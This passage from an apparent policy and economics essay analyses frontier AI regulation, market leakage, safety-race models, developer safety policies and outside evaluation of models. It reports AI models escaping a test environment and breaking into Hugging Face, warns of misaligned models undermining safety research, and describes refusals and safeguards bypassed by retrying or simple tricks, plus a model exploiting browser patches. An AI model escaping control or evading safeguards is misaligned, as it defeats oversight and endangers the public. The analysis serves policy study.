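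The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, as Epoch AI notes. The AI Act presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate models below it. Developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use, can skip some of the technical documentation. They lose that exemption if the model poses systemic risk, so developers of powerful open-weight models have the same duties as developers of closed ones.

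### Which open-weight developers qualify

Developers based in China are not exempt. The state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and the EU's rules also cover foreign suppliers.

The computing test exempts more of them. In October 2025 DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It is unclear whether DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 has crossed it since. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters on any one token. A model that used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of the American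 one. Later training would add to that total.

Outsiders cannot easily check. Epoch AI labels even its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, "speculative".

Among open-weight developers, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and Amazon easily exceed the revenue threshold because revenue from their other businesses counts. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax were probably below it in 2025. The computing test applies to each model separately, so a company above the revenue threshold can publish a smaller model that its framework does not have to cover.

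New York dropped a clause from the RAISE Act that would have closed part of this gap. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the clause covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. If the American accusations against Moonshot are true, Kimi K3 could have qualified without reaching 10^26 operations, provided its computing cost that much. The state would first have had to prove the distillation, which is difficult from outside the company.

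Enforcement is harder still, because a state attorney general can fine a company with no American office but may never collect the money. The EU has stronger powers, since its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and order a developer to withdraw one, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and withdrawing an open-weight model does not delete the copies people have downloaded.

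Chinese rules do not clearly fill the gap. DeepSeek helped draft a voluntary national standard for generative AI, but the standard does not mention frontier risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

Rising training budgets will bring more developers under the rule if the threshold stays where it is. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes each year so that the definition covers models "at the frontier", and raising the threshold would exempt the followers again. California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

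### How customers move to exempt firms

When a rule reduces the activity of the firms it binds, leakage is the share of the lost activity that moves to firms it does not bind. In the first dominant-firm example, buyers want 100 − P units and the fringe sells P − 20, so the dominant firm's marginal revenue is 60 − Q when it sells Q units. If a safety rule raises the dominant firm's cost from $20 to $30 a unit and leaves the fringe's unchanged, the dominant firm sells 30 units instead of 40. The price rises from $40 to $45, and the fringe's sales rise from 20 to 25. The dominant firm loses 10 units and the fringe gains 5, so leakage is 50%.

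The second half of the table repeats the exercise with a fringe that expands four times as readily, selling 4(P − 20).

| Fringe supply | Rule binds | Price | Dominant firm sells | Fringe sells | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P − 20 | Nobody | $40 | 40 | 20 | |
| P − 20 | Dominant firm only | $45 | 30 | 25 | 50% |
| P − 20 | Everyone | $47.50 | 35 | 17.5 | None |
| 4(P − 20) | Nobody | $28 | 40 | 32 | |
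| 4(P − 20) | Dominant firm only | $33 | 15 | 52 | 80% |
| 4(P − 20) | Everyone | $37 | 35 | 28 | None |

For small changes, the quantities in the Lerner index formula also give the leakage:

leakage = (1 − s)f / (e + (1 − s)f)

The top of the fraction is the fringe's extra output when the price rises by 1%, and the bottom is that extra output plus the purchases buyers give up. In the first case, the fraction is (1/3 × 2) / (2/3 + 1/3 × 2), or 50%. A fringe that expands easily therefore weakens both the leader's market power and the rule on the leader.

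The dominant firm's profit falls from $800 to $450 if the rule binds it alone, but only to about $613 if the rule binds everyone. The fringe's profit rises from $200 to about $313 if the rule binds only the dominant firm. A dominant firm that expects regulation therefore has a commercial reason to want the rule to cover its small rivals too, whatever it thinks about safety.

A safety rule is meant to make each use of a model less dangerous, and lost sales are a side effect. Suppose the rule halves the risk from each use of the leader's model, and each use of a fringe model is k times as risky as the leader's was before the rule. In the first case, total risk goes from 40 + 20k to 15 + 25k, so it falls as long as k is below 5. With the more responsive fringe, the rule raises total risk once k exceeds about 1.6. Fringe models whose safeguards anyone can remove could plausibly be that risky,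 at least in the hands of the minority of users who want to do harm.

### Leakage in California's electricity market

Economists have studied leakage most in climate policy, where one state often limits emissions while its neighbours do not. Fowlie (2009), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated a carbon price that applied to power plants in California but not to plants in other states that sell electricity there.

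Fowlie's 2007 working paper simulates a market with the same structure as the dominant-firm model, with eleven large companies and a fringe of small price-takers. It uses data on individual plants to estimate output and emissions for every hour of 2004 at carbon prices of $10 and $25 a ton. A rule covering only some plants achieved just 32% to 37% of the cuts that a rule on all plants would have made, and each ton saved cost more than twice as much. Higher emissions from plants outside the rule offset 62% to 65% of the reductions inside it. When Fowlie assumed that every company was a price-taker, this leakage cancelled the cuts completely at $10 a ton.

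Buyers in the simulation never reduce their electricity use, so the formula would put the leakage of sales at 100%. Emissions leaked less, probably because transmission lines limited imports and the out-of-state plants that took over were sometimes cleaner. Hosts of open-weight models face no transmission limits, though they do need chips. Fowlie's rule also differs from the AI laws in exempting plants by location, whereas the laws exempt developers by size.

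Leakage does less damage if the firms that lose business pollute more than the firms that gain it. In Fowlie's theoretical model, a partial rule can then do more good than a complete one. The AI equivalent would be a customer who moves from a leader's model to a weaker one that can do less harm. That could reduce the risk of severe accidents while making deliberate misuse harder to detect.

A rule leaks less when it covers what people buy, regardless of where it was produced. In *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Initiatives*, Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015) estimated that California's carbon cap would raise emissions elsewhere by 45% of the domestic reduction if it ignored imported electricity. Covering imports and stopping suppliers from relabelling which plants served California would cut that to 9%. The state AI laws already cover models developed elsewhere on paper, so their leakage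 would come mainly from the size thresholds and weak enforcement.

### Why the example may exaggerate the cost

The $10 in the example is half the dominant firm's original cost, and real compliance costs are probably far smaller. If a developer spent $200 million a year on safety staff, tests and audits, that would be 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized sales in the third quarter of 2026. The threat of a state fine is also small, since $1 million paid for about half an hour of Anthropic's computing at its spending rate in the first half of the year. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of revenue is more serious. It would come to about $1 billion on Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone.

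Most of these costs also stay the same however much customers use the model. Such costs do not change the most profitable price, so they cause no leakage, but they could discourage a small company from growing past the threshold.

Safeguards that affect each request are more likely to send customers elsewhere. Monitoring adds a little to the cost of every answer, and a filter that refuses legitimate work makes the product worse, which acts like a price increase. A security tester whose questions about software flaws keep getting refused has a good reason to switch to an open-weight model. Risky users will make up a larger share of the people who leave for this reason than of customers in general, so a small loss of customers could matter more than its size suggests.

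### When one model is enough

Measuring leakage by use suits harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but not harms that someone could cause with a single capable model. Even if a rule on the leading developers moved no customers to other developers, so that leakage was zero, an intruder could still use Kimi K3 without safeguards.

Some severe harms depend only on what the leading developers do. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face on their own. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. Exempting smaller developers, however many there are, does not make a safety rule less effective against accidents like this one.

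Even so, SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report it. The law counts loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights, as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The other categories are very large-scale harm and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of such harm. EU law is broader here. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover some models that a developer never releases.

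### Delaying the leaders by two months

A stricter rule might make the largest developers delay releasing each new model, for example until an outside tester had finished with it. Suppose the delay is two months and open-weight models normally match a closed model four months after its release, which is near the middle of recent estimates. The effect of the delay depends on how open-weight developers make progress.

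| Case | Closed model comes out | Open-weight model matches it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 January | 1 May | 4 months |
| Rule, open developer works independently | 1 March | 1 May | 2 months |
| Rule, half of the delay passes to the open developer | 1 March | 1 June | 3 months |
| Rule, open developer has to learn from the closed model | 1 March | 1 July | 4 months |

If the open-weight developer works independently, the rule halves the gap but does not delay the date when anyone can download a model with that ability. This may do harm, because defenders have two months instead of four to use the stronger closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers get a comparable model. If the open-weight developer has to wait for the closed model's answers, the gap hardly changes, and the ability becomes freely available two months later.

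The table shows the delay to a model's release. If the leader's staff can keep working with the new model during the wait, the next model need not be late, and the leader loses only two months of its lead. If each wait also postpones the start of the next generation, the losses add up, and an independent follower that began four months behind would catch up after two generations.

The evidence on how much open-weight developers depend on the leaders is indirect. DeepSeek's researchers think their lag could grow by several months if they lost all access to American models' answers. A two-month wait is a much milder restriction, because developers could still copy the leaders' previous models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation, but Moonshot may have concentrated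 on other skills. The most likely result is between the extremes, with the gap shrinking by perhaps a month.

Anthropic has already chosen a delay of about this length. It gave selected organisations Mythos Preview two months before it released Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public. A rule requiring the same wait would have been little burden to Anthropic in that case, and would mainly have stopped a competitor from releasing sooner.

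### Leverage under the four structures

The same $10 cost per unit can cause no leakage or drive every customer away, depending on the market. The dominant firm was well ahead in the earlier example where hosts could sell any amount at $30 and buyers valued the leader's answers at $15 more. It charged $45 and sold 55 units. Its best price is still $45 after the rule, so it loses no customers and pays the whole cost out of its profit, which falls from $1,375 to $825.

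With parity, the leader loses that $15 advantage and cannot charge more than $30. The rule raises its costs to $30, so it would make no profit from selling, and the hosts take all its customers.

When several firms lead the market, it matters most whether the rule covers all of them. Suppose two equal leaders face the first fringe, and each chooses its output with the other's in mind. Each sells about 27 units at $33. If the rule binds both, they lose 13 units between them, and the fringe picks up half of those. If it binds only one, that firm loses 13 units. The other leader gains about 7 of them and the fringe about 3, so leakage is 75%.

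| Structure | Rule binds | Leakage of customers | Effect on a determined attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant firm with a better model | The leader | None | Blocks whatever only the leader's model can do |
| Leading group with a fringe | Both leaders | 50% | Blocks whatever only the leaders' models can do |
| Leading group with a fringe | One of two leaders | 75% | Depends on the other leader's voluntary safeguards |
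| Parity | Closed developers | 100% | None |
| Separate national markets | One country's leader | 50%, all to domestic rivals | None if another country's developers publish an equal model |

When national markets are separate, a rule looks as effective as it does with one dominant firm, because customers cannot switch to foreign developers. Model weights can still cross the border, so a regulator who watched only domestic sales would overestimate its ability to limit misuse.

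The 2026 market is closest to the second row. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI all pass the revenue test, so the state laws cover every likely member of the leading group. The group's models are also better than the fringe's, which should keep leakage below 50% for customers with difficult work. A safeguard that the laws encouraged would therefore apply to most AI spending, but it would stop an attacker only until someone published an equally capable model. AISI and Epoch AI estimate that this takes four to seven months for hacking skills.

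## Whether a secure leader spends more on safety

California, New York and Illinois let each large developer write its own safety framework, so developers still decide how much to spend on preventing harm. A strong market position could make a developer either more careful or less careful.

A company with large future profits has more to lose from an accident. Suppose a developer can earn an extra $1 billion by skipping a month of tests, but doing so raises the chance of an accident that destroys the company by two percentage points. If its future profits are worth $100 billion, skipping the tests costs it $2 billion on average, so it runs them. If competition has reduced those profits to $20 billion, the average cost is $0.4 billion, and skipping the tests is more profitable. A developer without a close rival also loses few customers by taking the extra month.

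But a company whose customers have no alternative can neglect them without losing their business. Competition usually pushes companies to fix faults and answer complaints, and a developer that is sure of keeping its customers might treat safety as another expense to cut.

The effect of competition on a safety measure depends largely on whom the measure protects. Customers want a model that does not delete their files, so developers compete to offer one. Customers gain almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from writing malware, and the filter sometimes gets in their way. Competition should therefore improve protection for customers and weaken it for everyone else.

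Even the more profitable developer in the example is not careful enough from the public's point of view. If the accident would do $1 trillion of damage to other people, skipping the tests costs those people $20 billion on average, and the company has no commercial reason to count that loss.

### Banks and vehicle inspections

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley tested whether profits make firms careful. When the government insures deposits, savers have little reason to avoid a reckless bank, so the bank's main reason for caution is the future profits it would lose if it failed. Keeley argued that growing competition in the United States had reduced those profits and led banks to take more risk.

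Keeley studied large American banking companies in the 1970s and 1980s, using the ratio of a bank's market value to the book value of its assets as a sign of market power. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them less likely to fail. Good management could explain part of this, since it can both raise a bank's value and lower its risk.

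John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that arguments like Keeley's leave out the borrowers. A bank with market power charges more for loans. Borrowers who owe more are more likely to go bankrupt, and they choose riskier projects because only a large success would leave them anything after repaying the bank. In this theory, a more concentrated banking market can therefore be more dangerous.

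AI developers resemble Keeley's banks because other people would bear the worst losses. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the rest of the damage would fall on the public.

Boyd and De Nicoló's argument also has a counterpart in AI. A dominant firm's high prices let the fringe sell more. If the fringe takes fewer precautions, the leader's market power may make the leader safer and the rest of the market riskier.

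Competition can make inspections more lenient when customers want less safety. Drivers benefit from a lenient emissions test, while the pollution affects everyone else. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed.

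The comparison with inspection stations fits AI safeguards against misuse best, since users who dislike refusals can switch to a more permissive model. It fits accidents inside a laboratory less well, because customers don't want them. The effect may also have been stronger for inspections because stations, unlike AI developers, had limited freedom to compete on price.

### Models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e is their enmity towards the winner. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone,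 so when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's skill, and the leader is Δ ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win only by lowering its own safety to about s − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the two are equal:

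s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

In this model, a secure leader is safer. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time, while a leader that is a full point ahead takes every precaution.

The number of teams matters too. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2. A μ of 2 means that skill can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

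| Teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer in skill. Each team is also less likely to win, so it worries less about the consequences of winning with poor precautions. But extra teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely wins.

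More information increases the danger in the table because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, cuts its precautions to compensate. This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their two-country version, a country whose performance is d ahead wins with probability

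1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, the country wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% if m is 20. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, and countries that learn they are close cut safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge unless m is high.

Today's AI market looks like a race with a low m, because the best model changes every few months and developers that fall behind can recover. If AI began to automate research and small leads grew on their own, m would rise, and knowing that a rival was close could become more dangerous.

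In both models, the competitors choose their level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady pace below their top speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

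In one possible outcome, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, a secure leader has a reason to wait. A firm that is behind always develops at full speed. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what safety research supports, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

Two equal firms can also end up racing even when both would be better off pacing. Suppose their profits grow by 8% a year if both race and by 4% if both pace themselves to safety research, and they discount future profit at 10%. Pacing is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04), or about 17 times current yearly profit. Racing with a yearly disaster risk of h is worth 1/(0.02 + h) times current yearly profit, so it is worth less than pacing once h exceeds 4%. The firms can still keep racing above that level, because a firm that stops alone remains exposed to the risk its rival creates.

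Secrecy makes pacing harder in this model. If firms can hide new AI models for a while, each can build a larger lead before the other responds, so each is more tempted to abandon the slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the danger, but their teams could not respond to one another. AI developers can, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether they should disclose internal models.

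### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both depend partly on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models whose dangerous capabilities it rates High or Critical. OpenAI may lower them if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

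The last condition prevents two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other, because neither may drop below the other. It gives much less protection against an open-weight rival. Anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so OpenAI could keep very few safeguards and still be more protective. OpenAI's restraint would then depend mostly on the condition about overall risk, which should hold it back as long as its models can do more damage than the open-weight one.

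Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

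The remaining specific promises concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
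| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

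The first row is the secure-leader argument written as company policy. Anthropic's promises are weakest in the last row, where competition is most likely to push it to cut corners.

If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its mission, must approve the decision. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' support, so this check may be weaker than it looks.

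Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that earlier versions of the policy allowed the company to drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones.

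GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that honesty about these limits is better than promises a company won't keep, but raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points are reasonable, because a promise that a company abandons under pressure offers little protection but still makes backing down more embarrassing.

### How the companies behaved in 2026

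OpenAI took on a large safety cost while competing with Anthropic. After the Hugging Face break-in, it introduced monitoring that checks every token a model produces and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking and needed stronger safeguards.

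A developer with large margins can afford such monitoring more easily than a host of open-weight models can. If OpenAI's costs resemble those of Anthropic, which spends less than 18 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, the monitoring would cost it less than 4 cents per dollar of revenue. A host that sells close to cost would have to raise its price by nearly 20%, and its customers could buy the same model elsewhere.

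OpenAI acted only after an accident, though. It had not been running the monitoring on the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do. He was describing an error of judgement, but haste could have contributed to it.

The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. While the facts are in dispute, the episode is poor evidence about competition.

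Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. Nolan reports that Anthropic considers automated research essential to keeping up with its rivals, but warns that its models already do a growing part of its safety research, that misaligned models could undermine that work, and that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned. Companies list many unlikely dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Still, Anthropic is telling investors that competition requires automated research, which could make its models harder to check.

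### A lagging fringe and an equal rival

A leader loses much less profit from a delay when its nearest competitor is months behind. In the earlier example with hosts, the leader's better model is worth $15 more per unit to buyers, and the leader's profit is $1,375. Suppose this advantage comes from a four-month lead and shrinks in proportion to the lead. A one-month delay then reduces the advantage to $11.25 and the profit to about $1,248, a loss of 9%.

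Suppose the competitor is another leading developer with the same costs, only one month behind. The better model is worth $3.75 more, so the leader can charge $23.75 and make about $286. If it waits a month, the two models are equal, competition pushes the price down to $20, and the profit disappears. Real customers switch more slowly, but the difference in pressure is still likely to be large. Most of the pressure on Anthropic to hurry therefore probably comes from OpenAI.

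The fringe also weakens caution by lowering the leader's future profits, the incentive that made Keeley's banks careful. Once attackers can download a similar model, a developer may reasonably see less reason to keep paying for safeguards against misuse, though this doesn't justify neglecting precautions against accidents.

Fudenberg and Koh leave out this effect because in their model the risk depends only on the most capable firm. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser of the race affect safety too. The more the loser affects safety, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own care.

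How much risk followers take may depend on how hostile they are to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, predicts that a moderately hostile or weak follower will not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a further result, that a larger gap between competitors raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low. Moonshot does not fit the prediction that followers wait well, since it published Kimi K3's weights while still behind. However, a commercial release is a much smaller gamble than the military technologies the model describes.

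A fringe could also release Anthropic from its promise to wait. The promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Anthropic does not define "soon". If open-weight developers stay about four months behind, even a developer with no equal rival might decide that this condition is not met.

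## What outside testing can find, and how much warning it gives

Anthropic's promise to wait depends on evidence about what its competitors can build. Developers test their own models, but they have a stake in the results. Outside evaluators also test them, mainly the non-profit METR and two government institutes, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States. What these evaluators can achieve depends first on whether the developer keeps the model's weights private.

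### Before and after release

An evaluator with early access to a closed model can measure its abilities, try to break its safeguards and ask the developer to repair them. Finding a problem late is still useful, because the developer can change or withdraw the model. The evaluator can't do either itself, so it has to persuade the developer, or a regulator that can order the developer to act.

An evaluator can test an open-weight model before release too, if the developer cooperates. The evaluator can still test the model after release, but nobody can fix the copies people already have or stop users from removing the safeguards. Sometimes users don't need to remove them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's security tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

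Open weights also make an evaluator's job easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission. But CAISI could not learn from the weights alone how Z.ai uses its unreleased models or how closely it supervises them.

It is easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

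### Why dangerous abilities spread

Open-weight models will probably match today's closed models after the lag, so testing the leading closed models also helps a government anticipate what open-weight models will be able to do. If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in a closed model in April, attackers may have it by autumn through an open-weight model, even if the closed model's safeguards never fail.

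Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better chips and methods reduce the cost of training a model of any given ability. This has an access effect, where more developers can afford to train such a model, and a performance effect, where developers with large budgets can train a better model for the same money.

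Suppose training a model with a certain ability costs $1 billion today, and the cost falls to a third each year. A developer with $100 million can afford it after about two years, and one with $10 million after about four. After two years, a leader that still spends $1 billion can train a model that would cost $9 billion today. The leader therefore discovers each new ability first, but smaller developers can afford it later.

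On these figures, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would trail by about two years. Open-weight developers have budgets at most that large but trail by months, so falling costs are probably not the only thing helping them. Published research and distillation likely help too. The leaders also use much of their computing power for experiments, so the gap in the cost of a single training run may be smaller than the gap in total spending.

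Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* applies the same pattern to policy. Tracking how close anyone is to human-level AI is a "frontier target", so a government can do it by watching the few largest developers. Stopping novices from using AI to attack the power grid is a "fixed-capability target". More models can help with such an attack each year, so a ban on access has to reach more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

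Abilities may also reach consumer hardware faster than Toner assumed. Toner wrote that an ability often takes only a couple of years to get from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip in a laptop, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

### The adaptation buffer

Instead of a permanent ban, Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. It begins with a clear forecast, which may come before any model has the ability, and ends when the ability is widely available.

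Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases of models with dangerous abilities, which Toner supports as a temporary measure, and evaluators can lengthen it by forecasting those abilities earlier. Toner's examples of how to use the time include helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building defensive software with the best models, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner disclaims expertise in both cybersecurity and biosecurity.

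*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends reducing the harm from abilities that have already spread. It argues that controlling which models exist and who gets them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block beneficial uses.

The buffer could still be too short. Toner worries that someone could find a technique that suddenly makes released models much better at hacking, or that several threats could arrive together. Toner also excludes the danger that AI systems escape control. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, there was no lag between the first models gaining the ability and the harm.

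### A warning that came true

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic limited the model's release in April so that defenders could fix their software first.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff already have Mythos Preview |
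| 7 April | Selected defenders get access |
| August | Z.ai releases the open-weight GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 October | Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 defeated six successive versions of the Firefox browser |

The selected defenders had at most four to five months. An outside test in February could have given them about six more weeks if the result had been passed on at once. The ability that spread was probably weaker than the original, because Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3's hacking skills slightly below those of GPT-5.5, another closed model from April.

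Fasano and colleagues report that simple tricks got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

### Can defenders use the time?

The selected organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software during their head start. Finding a flaw protects users only once the repair reaches them, and Epoch's October experiments show how much can go wrong before that happens.

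Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before it sends them to users, and describes them as ordinary improvements to avoid alerting attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) call the time between publication and delivery the patch gap. They gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox and the information that was public when that version came out. The model identified which changes were security fixes and used them to build an attack that could steal files and saved passwords from anyone who opened a web page.

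Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, reports that the attack worked on every version of Firefox that was current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), each attack took the model 12 to 48 hours and relied partly on a flaw that nobody had made public. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch reported it. The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of attempts, though a stronger model might succeed.

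Early access to a strong model can therefore put users at risk. Defenders who find more flaws publish more repairs, and each repair shows attackers a flaw they can exploit until users install the repair. Suppose users install a repair two weeks after it is published, and an attacker's model needs two days to work out how to exploit the flaw. Users are then exposed for 12 days, however many months of warning Mozilla had. If they install the repair within a day, they are protected before the attacker is ready.

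Epoch recommends shortening the patch gap and not fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Browsers are a relatively easy case because most update themselves. A hospital or a water company with old equipment would probably take much longer to install a fix.

AISI reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to adopt basic protections and to use AI in their defences. Basic protections make sense when there is little time to prepare, because organisations can adopt them without predicting which flaw attackers will find.

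The Firefox case also suggests that when nobody can recall a model, an evaluator can still help by warning the developers of software the model can attack. Epoch could not have made GLM-5.3 safe, so it told Mozilla, which fixed Firefox.

### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI tests the leading Chinese open-weight models soon after release and has worked with AISI on one of them.

| Model | Release | Results published | Main findings |
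|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December | 40% on a set of hacking exercises, against 73.5% for GPT-5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July | Refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an attack |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, weights planned by 27 July | 23 July | Finished a simulated company attack once in ten attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 17 September | Strongest open-weight model for hacking so far |

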